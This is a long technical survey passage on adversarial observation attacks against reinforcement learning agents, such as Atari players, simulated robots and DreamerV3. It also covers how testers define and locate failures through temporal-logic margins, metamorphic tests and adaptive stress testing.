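In an ordinary Markov decision process, some deterministic policy is at least as good as every other policy from every starting state. But here the coin-tosser beats every deterministic policy from state 1, and no policy is best from all three states. To match "always stay" from states 2 and 3, a policy must earn the reward at every step there, so it must stay no matter what the adversary shows it. If it had even a small chance of moving on when shown state 1, the adversary would show it state 1. But a policy that always stays earns nothing from state 1, where the coin-tosser earns 50.

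A designer can still choose a policy by deciding which starting states matter. "Always stay" averages 66.7 and does better than the coin if all three states are equally likely, but the coin does better if every run starts in state 1. The theorem also covers only policies that react to the current observation, and a policy with memory may do better.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, showed how much memory can help. Their agent crosses a small grid with traps, and the adversary may report its position as one of the four neighbouring cells. The agent's policy was an exact table, and it was optimal without an adversary. Under attack, the agent repeatedly walked into a trap. The researchers then computed a policy with eight internal memory states for use against this adversary, and it got a nearly perfect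 score. They did not report how well this policy holds up against a new adversary trained to attack it. The table's failure shows that even a policy without a neural network can be vulnerable, simply because it treats every reading as correct.

### A guarantee that is usually too weak to use

The 2020 paper also limits how much a victim can lose. The limit depends on how far an allowed error can shift the victim's action probabilities, which Zhang and colleagues measure by total variation distance, written D. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of actions. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no action in common. If V(s) is the victim's return without an adversary and R_max is the largest possible reward, ignoring its sign, then

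max over s of [V(s) − Ṽ(s)] ≤ α · max over s and ŝ in B(s) of D(π(· | s), π(· | ŝ))

α = 2 · [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · R_max

A policy whose action probabilities hardly respond to small errors therefore cannot lose much, but α can be large. At γ = 0.99, γ/(1 − γ)² is 9,900, so α is about 19,800 times R_max. Every return at this discount lies between −100 and +100 times R_max, so the loss can never exceed 200 times R_max. The bound improves on this limit only when D is below 200/19,800, or about 1%. At γ = 0.9 the threshold is about 11%. In the three-state example, D is 1 for the normally optimal policy, and the bound allows a loss of 19,800 where the real loss is 100.

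The formula contains a square because errors compound. With γ = 0.99, the victim effectively looks about 100 steps ahead, and a wrong action at any of those steps can spoil all the steps after it. The bound assumes this happens everywhere, and it uses the largest D over all states, including states the victim never visits.

For some agents, the bound is useful only if no allowed error changes the agent's action in any state. A deep Q-network (DQN), for example, estimates Q(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s, and always takes the action with the highest estimate. An error either leaves that action unchanged, which makes D zero, or changes it, which makes D one. The bound has mattered more as a reason to train policies whose actions change little under small errors.

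### Attacks from weak to strong

A robot's sensors give continuous readings, so nobody can list its states and solve the equation exactly. Practical attacks use other methods to find harmful errors, and most define B(s) as a box in which each input may move up or down by at most ε.

The cheapest attack is the one that Huang and colleagues used on Atari agents in 2017. Mohan and colleagues write it as

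õ = o + ε · sign(∇ₒ L(π, o))

where o is the true observation, õ is the false one, and L is a loss that grows as the policy moves away from the action it would normally take. The gradient, ∇ₒ, gives the direction in which to shift each input. A stronger version takes ten steps of ε/10 and recalculates the gradient after each. Zhang and colleagues (2020) ran a ten-step attack on DQN agents with ε = 1/255, a single brightness level on an ordinary screen. In Pong, the agent went from winning every point to losing every point. Its score in Freeway fell from 34 to 0, and in BankHeist from 1,308 to 56.

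A robot's actions are also continuous, so an attacker cannot simply switch the agent from one discrete action to another. For this case, Zhang and colleagues proposed the maximal action difference attack, which looks for the allowed observation that changes the action most. Both the difference and its gradient are zero at the true observation, so the attack adds random noise to move the search away from that point.

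A large change of action may be harmless, so other attackers use an estimate of value. They search for the false observation ŝ that makes the agent choose the worst action for the true state s, by minimising Q(s, π(ŝ)). This requires a good estimate of Q, but PPO, the algorithm that trained most of the simulated robots in these experiments, learns only V(s), the value of a state. Attackers who minimise V(ŝ) instead find observations that resemble bad situations, but the agent may still respond to them with a sensible action.

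Zhang and colleagues' solution, the robust Sarsa attack, is to run the frozen victim and learn a new estimate of Q from the results. They penalise estimates that jump when the action changes slightly, because false jumps would mislead the search. A simulated two-legged walker had a normal return of 4,620. With ε set to 0.05 for both attacks, minimising V reduced the return only to 4,589, while robust Sarsa reduced it to 914, so a tester who had tried only the first attack would have called the walker robust.

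Attackers can also save their effort for the moments that matter, as Kos and Song did in Pong. To pick those moments, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, used the gap between the best and worst actions:

ω(s) = max over a of Q(s, a) − min over a of Q(s, a)

When the gap is small, the victim's action hardly matters. In Pong, attacking only when the gap was among the largest 25% seen so far was nearly as effective as attacking every frame, since the victim lost by 20.8 points instead of 21. In Freeway, the same approach cut the score from 34.1 to 19.6, while attacking every frame cut it to 1.2. In the shooting game Doom, attacking a quarter of the frames cut the score only from 75 to 55, while attacking all of them cut it to −354. So a few decisions determine the result in Pong, but in the other two games the harm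 seems to build up over many decisions.

The strongest general method is to train the adversary by reinforcement learning. In the 2021 paper by Zhang and colleagues, the adversary was a network that takes in the true state and outputs an error for each of the victim's inputs. A program clips the errors to the allowed range, the victim acts on the altered inputs, and the adversary receives the negative of the victim's reward. This training approximates the solution of the Bellman equation by trial and error. It requires running the victim many times and observing its rewards, but not access to its gradients.

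They compared the attacks on four simulated robots, averaging 50 runs for each figure. ε applies to the sensor readings after they are normalised to a common scale.

| | Hopper (ε = 0.075) | Walker2d (ε = 0.05) | Ant (ε = 0.15) | HalfCheetah (ε = 0.15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 3,167 | 4,472 | 5,687 | 7,117 |
| Random errors | 2,101 | 3,007 | 5,261 | 5,486 |
| Victim's own value estimate | 1,464 | 3,424 | 4,934 | 5,761 |
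| Largest change of action | 1,410 | 2,869 | 1,759 | 1,836 |
| Robust Sarsa | 794 | 1,336 | 268 | 489 |
| Trained adversary | 636 | 1,086 | −872 | −660 |

Random errors reduced the ant's return by 7%, while errors of the same size from a trained adversary reduced it by more than 100%. The Robust Sarsa attack made the ant and the cheetah more or less stop, while the trained adversary made them run backwards, which gave them negative returns.

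For robust Sarsa and the trained adversary, Zhang and colleagues tried many settings and reported the most damaging, which is fair for a worst-case test but takes far more computation than the other attacks. Agents trained with the same method can also differ, so one agent's result is a poor guide to the method. The walker in this table lost a third of its return to random errors, while the one from the 2020 paper, also trained with PPO and tested at the same ε, lost only 3%.

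### Why the biggest error is not the most harmful

Several of these attacks maximise an error at each step, while the tester wants the lowest return over the whole run. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues, 2021) uses a small grid to show that these two aims can conflict. One exit from the grid pays +1 and another pays −1. The best and worst routes pass through the same cell, and both leave it by moving right. An attack that always pushes the victim away from its preferred action will stop it from moving right in that cell, and so keep it from reaching the −1 exit. The most damaging adversary would leave that observation alone and interfere later.

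Their Atari results suggest that this happens in practice. They attacked one type of agent in four games, first with a single gradient step and then with ten smaller ones, which should be better at changing the agent's current action. In Qbert the agent scored 193 under the single-step attack and 412 under the ten-step attack. Ten steps also did less harm in Space Invaders and BeamRider, and in Pong both attacks reduced the score to about its minimum. Each score is an average of only five plays, so the individual differences may be due to chance, but optimizing the change to the current action more thoroughly clearly did not make the attack more harmful.

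Qiaoben and colleagues' own attack has two stages. They first train a separate "deceptive" policy to get the lowest possible return in the same environment, with no victim involved. Then, at each step, they look for the allowed error that brings the victim's action closest to the deceptive policy's. The long-term planning happens in the first stage, so the second needs only ordinary gradient steps. The attack cut the hopper's return to 112, compared with 637 under a trained adversary. It also beat the trained adversary on the walker and the ant, but not on the cheetah. With images, where a trained adversary would have to learn thousands of pixel changes at once, it cut a DQN agent's score in Qbert from 9,402 to 14. The method depends on small errors being able to trigger the deceptive policy's actions. If no allowed error triggers the action that policy calls for, the victim may end up somewhere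 outside the plan.

A step-by-step attack also spreads its errors over every input, although a robot may depend on only a few joint angles at a given moment. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning in Robotics via Adaptive Gradient-Masked Adversarial Attacks*, use reinforcement learning to find which inputs matter for the long-run return, and give those inputs larger errors. The chosen inputs get 50% to 73% of the full ε under their formula, and the others get the rest. They report that this attack lowers returns and slows movement more than earlier attacks did, and causes more falls.

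### Making the victim do something in particular

Minimising an agent's return does not always cause the worst outcome. In *RAT*, Bai, Liu and colleagues (2024) give the example of a robot that collects coins in a room with a bomb. An adversary that minimises the return will keep the robot away from the coins, but it gains nothing by steering the robot into the bomb, because the reward counts only coins. They conclude that an attacker who wants a specific accident, or a tester who fears one, should target that accident directly.

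Their method learns the target behaviour from comparisons. A judge sees two short clips of behaviour and picks the one closer to what the attacker wants. The method fits a reward function to many such choices and uses it to train an "intention policy" that shows what the attacker wants the victim to do. The adversary then learns observation errors that make the victim's actions resemble the intention policy's.

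The victims were simulated robot arms, each trained for one task, such as opening a window. In one set of tests, the adversary had to make the arm do the opposite of its task, and in another, it had to make the arm take an object to a place far from its goal. Across the 16 tests, the adversary succeeded in 72.5% to 99% of runs, compared with 0% to 5.5% for random errors. An adversary trained directly on the same learned reward, without the intention policy, succeeded in 0% to 63% of runs. When Bai and colleagues gave that simpler adversary the true reward for the target behaviour, it outperformed their method in two of the tests.

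The judge in these experiments was a script that always answered correctly, and it made between 1,000 and 9,000 comparisons per task. People would make mistakes and take a long time to make that many comparisons. Bai and colleagues also made a simulated cheetah run backwards and a walker balance on one leg, but they show these results as pictures and give no success rates. The arm experiments are stronger evidence that small errors can make an agent do the opposite of its task as well as fail at it, since an arm trained to open a window closed it instead.

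### What counts as a small error?

The limit ε is convenient because a computer can check it instantly, gradient methods work well with it, and attacks with the same ε are easy to compare. But researchers have not agreed on a value. In their 2020 experiments, Zhang and colleagues used values from 0.05 to 1.5 for different simulated robots. Mohan and colleagues complain that papers also differ in their attack settings and measures, which makes claims of robustness hard to compare.

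A box of this kind also contains observations that could never occur. A robot reports both the angle and the speed of each joint, and an adversary may make the reported angle rise from one step to the next while the reported speed is negative. Both numbers are within their limits, but a simple consistency check would catch the contradiction. Errors that flip from +ε to −ε fifty times a second are also unlike the slow drift or constant offset of many faulty sensors. Some of the returns in the table may therefore be lower than any real sensor fault would cause.

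Sun and colleagues make the opposite complaint about images, that the limit is too strict. In a driving simulator, they changed every pixel of a camera picture by up to 15/255. The picture looked grainy, but the pedestrians at the crossing were still there. Sun and colleagues argue that recent defences look strong because attacks of this type can hardly alter what a picture means. A defence can filter out the grain and recover the scene.

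Their attack, SHIFT, instead generates a new picture with a diffusion model, a network that makes images by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. They train the model to produce the next frame of a game or drive from earlier frames. During an attack, they nudge each denoising step towards pictures that would make the victim choose an action with a low Q in the true state. A second network, trained only on real frames, steers the result towards pictures that look normal.

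SHIFT has two versions. One starts from the true history and changes a detail, for example by deleting a pedestrian from the crossing. The other continues the false frames the victim has already seen, so the car appears to have passed the crossing before it gets there.

Sun and colleagues tested both versions in Freeway against a defence that uses its own diffusion model to clean each frame. The defended agent scored between 28.5 and 30.8 under attacks that could change each pixel by at most 1/255 or 15/255, while an undefended agent normally scores 34.1. Changing a detail cut the score to 21.8, and inventing a history cut it to 10.6. On a standard similarity measure, where 1 means identical, frames with a changed detail scored 0.999 and frames with errors of up to 15/255 scored between 0.59 and 0.75. Removing one small object changes a few pixels a lot and leaves the rest alone. A limit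 on each pixel rules out that change but allows faint grain over the whole picture, even though the grain is easier to see.

A careful detector could notice SHIFT when objects vanish between frames, and a single true frame would expose an invented history. Sun and colleagues describe a three-way trade-off between changing the meaning of a picture, staying consistent with what the victim has seen, and staying close to the truth. No attack they tested did best on all three. They assume an attacker who sees the true state in real time, knows the victim's policy and defences, and can replace the camera feed. As with the rival attack on KataGo, an attacker with that much control may have simpler ways to do harm.

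If SHIFT makes the camera show a convincing empty crossing, even a perfect driver who saw only that image would drive on, so the attack's success does not by itself show a flaw in the policy. The same is true of the three-state example, where the adversary could make any state look like any other. An attack that deletes a pedestrian from the image measures how much the system depends on one camera, and the remedy may be a second sensor. But when faint grain makes an agent lose at Pong, the ball and paddles are still plain to see, and a better policy would have played as usual. Small numerical limits on the changes are useful for finding flaws in the policy, because they usually leave enough information in the observation to choose the right action.

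### Agents that keep a model of the world

Most of the agents attacked so far act on the current observation or a short stack of recent ones. DreamerV3 instead learns a model of how its surroundings change and acts on that model's internal state, which it updates with every new image. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *CIVA* that this makes the agent harder to attack frame by frame. The internal state combines the new image with the model's prediction, so brief, unrelated errors tend to have little lasting effect.

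Their attack has an offline stage and an online one. Offline, they run the victim for 600 frames and compute, for each frame, the error that most lowers the victim's value estimate. Each error is a list of 12,288 numbers, one for every colour value in a 64 by 64 picture. They then use singular value decomposition, a standard way to find the main patterns in a large table of numbers, to extract the 32 patterns that best account for the 600 errors. Online, the attack only has to choose how much of each pattern to add, which means 32 numbers per frame instead of 12,288. It also blends one part of each new choice with three parts of the previous one so that the error changes smoothly.

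With ε = 24/255, CIVA cut DreamerV3's return on a simulated walking task from 952 to 704, while the largest-change attack cut it only to 935. A fixed pattern, the same in every frame, cut it to 731, which fits the idea that persistent errors do more harm than fleeting ones. In Pong, the agent's average winning margin fell from 21 points to 3.

Wang and colleagues then removed parts of the attack to see which ones mattered. With 32 random patterns in place of the extracted ones, the loss on the walking task fell from 26% to 7%. With no patterns and a free choice of every pixel, it was 13%. Removing the smoothing raised the loss slightly, to 27%. If DreamerV3 resisted attacks mainly because it averages out jittery errors, smoothing should have helped the attack, so that explanation is at best incomplete. Another variant targeted the victim's prediction of its next reward instead of its long-run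 value. It changed the victim's action probabilities nearly as much as the full attack did but reduced the victim's return by only 5%, so here too the change in an agent's actions is a poor measure of harm.

DreamerV3 held up far better than the DQN agents of 2020. The DQN agents lost every point in Pong at an ε of 1/255, while DreamerV3 still won on average at 24/255. The comparison is rough, because Wang and colleagues started their attack only after 200 steps, allowed it few gradient steps per frame, and averaged only five games. They also tested no other agent with a world model. Nor did they use reinforcement learning to train an adversary against DreamerV3 for as long as it took to make the ant run backwards, so a stronger attack may close the gap.

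## How do testers recognise a failure when the inputs and outputs are only numbers?

In most of the attacks described so far, success was obvious because the agent lost a game or scored less. Many controller faults have no such sign, and nobody can spot them by reading joint torques, so the tester usually has to build a test oracle, a procedure that separates right outputs from wrong ones. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (Betten, Mazouni and colleagues, 2025) defines the oracle as a function that takes a trajectory and returns 0 for a pass or 1 for a failure, but choosing that function is hard.

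### Low scores and accidents

The easiest method is to call a run a failure if its return falls below some level, since the reward function already exists. *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compared reward with safety in agents that play the video game Super Mario Bros. The tests put agents with different sets of allowed moves into dangerous positions and counted how often they lost a life. Over four stages of training, the correlation between failure rate and average reward was −0.7, so reward was related to failure rate but could not replace it as a measure. Among the lightly trained agents, the one that died least often also earned the lowest reward. Such mismatches are one reason why the negative of the training reward is a poor objective for an attacker trying to make a walking robot fail.

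A tester can instead look for a safety event, such as a fall or a collision. In aviation, for example, a near mid-air collision occurs when two aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. But an event may not be the policy's fault. According to slides on testing automated vehicles from the Toyota Research Institute of North America, the rule "never crash" needs an "unless". If the tester controls another car, the easiest crash to find is one where that car rams the policy's car, which is waiting at a red light.

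Defining failure as an event also gives a search no guidance until the event happens. Ten thousand runs without a fall all count equally as passes, even if the robot nearly fell in one of them.

### Rules with a margin

Testers can define failures using temporal logic, a formal language for conditions that unfold over time. Its main operators are "always", "eventually" and "until". *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a vehicle that must come within 10 feet of its goal at some point in the next 100 seconds.

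If a robot's tilt must always stay under 60 degrees, a run with recorded tilts of 10, 25, 48 and 57 degrees is below the limit by 50, 35, 12 and 3 degrees. The rule has to hold at every moment, so the margin of the whole run is the smallest difference, 3 degrees. Researchers call this margin the robustness. A run that peaks at 44 degrees has a margin of 16, and a run that peaks at 64 has a margin of −4, so the robot broke the rule by 4 degrees.

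Of the first two runs, the 57-degree run came closer to failing. The margin shows this difference, but a pass-or-fail check would not. A search can therefore keep the pushes from that run, vary them a little and test whether the margin shrinks, which makes finding a failure an ordinary minimisation problem.

Margins for longer rules follow the same logic. The margin for "eventually" is the largest difference over time, because the condition only has to hold once. The margin for "and" is the smaller of the two margins it joins, and the margin for "or" is the larger. The aircraft rule requires that the two planes are always at least 500 feet apart horizontally *or* at least 100 feet apart vertically. If they are 450 feet apart horizontally and 130 feet apart vertically, the two margins are −50 and 30, so the margin at that moment is 30.

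Corso and colleagues warn that if a rule combines engine speed in revolutions per minute with rotation in radians, the difference in scale skews the result. Dividing each quantity by its range helps if the tester knows the range. Another method computes a separate margin for each quantity and learns during the search which margin is most worth reducing.

The tilt rule also gets some cases wrong. A robot that slowly rolls onto its side to rest will tilt past 60 degrees and count as a failure, although nothing bad has happened. If a four-legged robot's legs give way and it drops flat on its belly, its tilt hardly changes, so the fall doesn't count as a failure. A tester can add rules about body height and impact speed, but they will cover only the accidents that somebody thought of. The margin depends only on the worst moment, so a robot that tilts to 57 degrees once gets the same 3-degree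 margin as one that staggers along at 57 degrees for ten seconds.

### Comparing runs

When testers cannot specify correct behaviour, they can compare two runs and look for a difference that should not be there. One way is to put two systems in the same situation. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes a search for disturbances that cause the system under test, but not a baseline, to fail, which is useful for comparing two aircraft collision-avoidance systems. Like self-play, comparing two systems tends to miss faults that both share. It also works better on outcomes than on actions, because two good walking policies may lead with different feet.

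The other way is to run one system twice on related inputs, which software engineers call metamorphic testing. *MetaSpace* (2026) explains the idea with a program that computes sines. A tester who doesn't know the sine of some awkward number x can still check that the program gives the same answer for x and for π − x. For a robot with a symmetrical body, mirroring the scene should mirror the action:

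π(mirror(s)) = mirror(π(s))

Suppose a robot steers 5 degrees left to avoid a box on its right. With the box on its left, it should steer 5 degrees right. If it drives straight instead, something is probably wrong, although neither steering angle looks wrong by itself.

Gross and colleagues stress that a correct controller must pass such a test, but that passing does not prove a controller correct. For example, a controller that always outputs zero passes the mirror test. In robotics, however, a violation is not always a fault, since a robot may walk well while favouring one leg.

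Valle, Segura and colleagues (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots*, tried paired runs on five policies that control a simulated robot arm from camera images and a written instruction. They began with 1,864 runs that had passed a goal check, a program that inspects where the objects end up, and altered each run in five ways. Three of the changes should leave the arm's path roughly as it was: replacing the verb with a synonym, adding an irrelevant object, and changing the lighting. Telling the robot *not* to do the task should change the path, and moving the target should shift it roughly in proportion.

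They compared paths using the Fréchet distance, which is the length of the shortest rope that could join two people the whole way as each walks along one of the paths without turning back. The table shows how many of the 9,320 altered runs each method marked as failures, at three tolerances for the difference between paths.

| Tolerance | Goal check only | Path comparison only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
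| 0.1 m | 640 | 3,527 | 3,655 |
| 0.2 m | 1,776 | 1,991 | 2,519 |
| 0.3 m | 2,877 | 882 | 1,418 |

The total number of failures found by path comparison means little, because Valle and colleagues set the tolerances at about the 20th, 50th and 80th percentiles of the distances in a preliminary analysis. The middle tolerance was therefore bound to flag about half the runs as failures. The kinds of failure are more informative. Those that only the goal check caught were mostly unfinished tasks. Path comparison also found collisions, shaky movements and needless detours, all of which can happen even when the object ends up in the right place. Adding an irrelevant object caused the most violations in most cases, but that object stood only 10 centimetres from the target, so a detour around it may be sensible.

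### Which failures are worth keeping?

Whichever method testers use to recognise failures, an unrestricted search tends to return absurd ones. Limiting the size and rate of change of each disturbance, as Shi and colleagues do, rules out the worst of them. A probability model can then rank the rest. Corso and colleagues define the most likely failure as the sequence of disturbances that is most probable in normal conditions, among all sequences that make the system fail.

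Suppose that the sideways pushes on a robot in normal use are independent and follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 newtons. The robot falls after three pushes of 20 newtons, and also after one push of 40 newtons followed by two of zero. The probability density of a sequence is proportional to exp(−(sum of squares)/200), which gives e⁻⁶ for the three moderate pushes and e⁻⁸ for the single hard one. The three moderate pushes are therefore about seven times as likely, and a developer should worry about them first. This ranking depends on how accurately the model describes real pushes. If pushes come from gusts of wind, for example, one push makes another more likely, so the three moderate pushes would be more than seven times as likely.

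According to Stanford AI Lab, the search should ideally minimise the margin until it finds a failure, then maximise the probability. In practice, it may be easier to combine both in one score throughout.

A failure should also have been avoidable. *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* calls a state "bad" if every possible policy would fail from it, so a test that starts there reveals nothing about the agent. The useful starting points are "boundary" states, which are not bad themselves but can lead to a bad state in a single action. To find them, the researchers had a simple search program play Mario. It tried one action after another, backing up whenever Mario died, until it found a route to the end of the level. The boundary states are the places on this route where the program had to back up, and the rest of the route proves that Mario could survive from each one.

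The test replays the route up to a boundary state and lets the agent play the next 40 moves. The agent with the most moves to choose from failed about 38% of these tests, and the one with only two to choose from failed 10%. The search took a few minutes on a laptop, while training had taken days on a cluster.

Betten and colleagues use trained policies, rather than search, to check that a test has a solution. They run several policies from the same starting state with the same random numbers and keep the test only if at least one passes, which guarantees that every remaining test is solvable. A test's difficulty score is the share of policies that fail it, except that a test they all fail scores 0 and is dropped. With five policies, a test that four fail scores 0.8. However, the method also discards solvable tests that all five policies fail, and if the policies share a weakness, those are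 the tests a developer most needs to see.

### From a failing run to its cause

A search may return a sequence of hundreds of disturbances, most of which had nothing to do with the failure. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) describes delta debugging, a standard way to shorten the sequence. The method splits the list into parts, tests each part alone and the list without that part, keeps a smaller list that still causes the failure, and repeats. If eight pushes topple a robot, the method might find that pushes 5 to 8 are enough, then that 6 and 7 are. But the robot reacts to every push, so removing an early one changes its posture when the later ones arrive.

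Chance is a bigger problem, because the classical method assumes that a test gives the same result every time. If the full sequence topples the robot in only 30% of runs, a single upright run after removing a push doesn't show that the push mattered. Even ten upright runs in a row would happen about 3% of the time if the push had made no difference. The 2026 paper develops versions of delta debugging for tests whose results vary between runs.

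A short list of pushes still doesn't show when the policy went wrong. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026), which is about agents that use websites, proves that every failed run has exactly one first fatal step. The proof assumes that the same action always has the same effect, that the number of steps is limited, that each run either succeeds or fails, and that the task was solvable at the start. In the proof, ν is 1 while some sequence of actions could still succeed, and 0 once none could. If success is possible after step 8, it was also possible after step 7, since the agent could take step 8 and carry on. So ν can never return from 0 to 1. Since ν starts at 1 when the task is solvable and ends at 0 when the run fails, it drops exactly once, at the fatal step.

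*Who Broke the System?* (2026), on teams of language-model agents, instead looks for the decisive step, the earliest one where replacing a single action with the ideal one, then letting the same agents continue, turns failure into success. This can be far from the fatal step. In the Go game that the team's expert analyzed, KataGo could have saved its ring until move 189, so the fatal step comes about there. But a single good move might have saved the ring dozens of moves earlier, and the decisive step would then be at that move. The fatal step shows how long a backup system would have had to intervene, while the decisive step is more useful for working out what the policy should have done differently.

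Neither is easy to compute for a robot, because nobody knows the ideal action. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) offers a practical substitute, which is to restart a coding agent from every step of a failed run and measure how often it succeeds. The success rate drops sharply at the step where the agent adopted a wrong idea, while the symptom, such as a failing test, appears later. A tester could do the same with a simulated robot by saving the simulator's state at each step. If the robot stays upright in 95 of 100 restarts from step 140 but in only 6 of 100 from step 155, something went wrong between those steps.

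The agent's own value estimates would be easier to obtain, but they are a poor guide to failure, as KataGo's overconfident estimates showed. *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (2023) used the spread of a simulated self-driving car's value estimates to pick out critical moments, and found that the spread did not distinguish dangerous driving well. A separate classifier, trained to recognise critical situations, worked better.

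If a tester has only a recording, a person or a program has to interpret it. *Recursive Self-Improvement of Visuomotor Policies through Local Recovery Supervision* (2026) uses an AI model for this. The model views about one frame per second, then examines suspicious intervals more closely. It marks the last normal state, the period when the problem may have begun, and the first moment with enough evidence of a failure. A closed gripper moving away while the object stays on the table is evidence of a missed grasp, but a brief pause is not evidence that the robot is stuck.

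A search can also return thousands of failures that share only a few causes. Valle and colleagues had two experts watch videos of 192 failures and describe in their own words what had gone wrong, which took each expert about an hour and a half. The researchers then sorted the answers into problems of manipulation, motion, and planning and reasoning. Betten and colleagues automate the sorting. They calculate two numbers from the trajectories that each test produces, use them to place the test on a grid, and keep only the hardest test in each cell. This keeps the collection varied, but two failures in different cells may still have the same cause.

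In *Algorithms for black-box safety validation*, Corso (2021) generates short descriptions of failures in temporal logic. The formulas come from genetic programming, which repeatedly alters and recombines candidates and keeps those that are best at producing failures. For a car approaching a crosswalk, one formula might mean "the pedestrian speeds up at some point in the first two seconds". A developer could read this description much faster than a list of accelerations.

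### Do explanations help people find faults?

People can find a rule easy to read and still misunderstand it. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people to check temporal-logic rules for a simple game of capture the flag on a grid. They had to decide whether each rule guaranteed a win for the blue team, allowed the team to lose, or could not be satisfied. They were right 45% of the time. Half of the rules were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

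The participants tended to approve the rules they saw, so they were usually right about valid rules and usually wrong about rules that allowed a loss. Approving a bad rule is the more dangerous mistake in a safety check. Translating the formulas into English or drawing them as decision trees made no significant difference, and people were almost as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers that claimed people could interpret such formulas, and none had tested the claim on anyone except the paper's own authors. In a follow-up by Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), also called *STL*, accuracy was 65%, and active practice did not significantly improve it, with or without feedback.

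These results also suggest caution about the rules testers write to detect failures, because a person may approve a rule that misses real ones.

Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022) studied fault-finding more directly in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*. Their 65 participants watched a reinforcement learning agent play a strategy game and looked for ten known errors in its predictions, some of which the researchers had exaggerated to make them noticeable. In one error, the agent predicted that a building would produce two soldiers in a round when it could produce only one. All participants saw the same explanation, a diagram of the moves the agent had considered, the positions it predicted and its estimated chances of winning. Half of them also followed a structured review, in which they wrote down what the agent had done, why, and what they would change.

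The structured group found 23% of the errors and the others found 8%, so even the better group missed most of them. The structured group also reported about twice as many problems, but its reports were slightly more accurate, so it was not just guessing more. Every group had the diagram, so the experiment measured the value of the review procedure but not of the explanation itself.

Other evidence is limited. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), thirteen graduate students tried to find out what triggered a simulated driver's bad behaviour, eight using one explanation tool and five using another. Groups that small would reveal only a very large difference between the tools. In *Interactive Explanations* (2021), thirteen people who were not experts in reinforcement learning used explanations to repair a Mario agent that failed at three points in a level. Both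 studies used scenes that a person can follow by watching, which is much easier than working out from joint angles and torques why a robot fell.

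## How do testers find failures that take many steps to develop?

Random disturbances rarely produce a failure that builds up over many steps. For example, suppose a drone is flying beside a wall and is hit at each time step by a gust of wind drawn from a standard normal distribution. A gust of at least 1.5 standard deviations towards the wall has a probability of about 6.7%. If the drone hits the wall only after four such gusts in a row, a random four-step run has about a 1 in 50,000 chance of ending in a crash. If it takes eight gusts, an eight-step run has a chance of about 1 in 2.5 billion.

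A pass-or-fail check gives a result only at the end of a run. Feedback after every step would make the search far easier. A tester who could see whether each gust had helped, and go back and redraw the ones that hadn't, would need about 15 tries per gust, or 120 for all eight.

*Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (Khandait, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) describes another way that small probabilities multiply. In its example, a failure occurs when a tractor and trailer reach a certain spot with both at the required angles. Only a narrow range of steering and speed inputs brings the vehicle near the spot, and only some of those runs end with both angles right. If one input in 1,000 gets near the spot, and one in 100 of those runs also meets the angle requirements, the tester needs about 100,000 runs per failure. Predicting each run more accurately doesn't reduce that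 number, because the tester still draws inputs without directing them toward failures.

### Any failure, or the most likely one?

Falsification is the search for any failure at all. A standard optimisation algorithm can do this by minimising the margin by which the system satisfies a temporal-logic requirement, or a simpler measure such as the distance by which a car missed a pedestrian.

The failure it finds may be a freak, so in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues look for the most likely failure instead.

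*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) gives two reasons for looking for the most likely failure. Developers can fix the weakness it reveals, and its likelihood is an upper limit on the likelihood of any other single failure. Many slightly less likely failures could still add up to a serious risk.

### Paying the tester for ordinary disturbances

Adaptive stress testing turns the search into a reinforcement learning problem in which the learner is the tester. The policy under test stays frozen inside a simulator. At each step the learner chooses a disturbance and the simulator moves forward. The simulator then returns the probability density of that disturbance, whether a failure has occurred, and, at the end, how close the run came to one. Lee and colleagues convert these into rewards:

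- log p(x | s) for each disturbance x chosen in state s
- a fixed bonus R, which may be zero, if the run ends in a failure
- −d if the run ends without a failure, where d is the miss distance

Adding log probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so among runs that end in failure, the one with the highest total reward is the most likely. There is no discounting, so an unlikely disturbance reduces the total reward by the same amount in the first step as in the last. A more severe crash earns no extra reward. Until the learner finds a failure, it uses the miss distance to identify which runs came closest to one.

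Suppose that four gusts of 1.5 push the drone into the wall, and that one gust of 4 followed by three of zero does too. For a standard normal gust, log p(x) is −x²/2 − 0.92, which gives these rewards:

| Gusts | Reward at each step | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 0, 0, 0 | −8.92, −0.92, −0.92, −0.92 | −11.68 |
| 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | −2.04, −2.04, −2.04, −2.04 | −8.18 |

The totals differ by 3.5, and e^3.5 is about 33, so the four moderate gusts are about 33 times as likely as the single large one. A tester who tried only single shocks would report the large gust and miss the more likely sequence. A single gust as likely as the four moderate ones could be only size 3, which might not cause a crash.

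The penalty for ending a run without a crash has to be large. A calm run with four gusts of zero scores −3.68 before any penalty. If the drone ends three metres from the wall and the penalty equals the distance in metres, the total is −6.68, which is still higher than the −8.18 for a crash with no bonus. The learner would then favour calm weather over a crash. In a study of pedestrian crossings, Koren and colleagues avoided this by setting the penalty at 10,000 plus 1,000 times the distance, so that even a very unlikely collision scored better than a miss.

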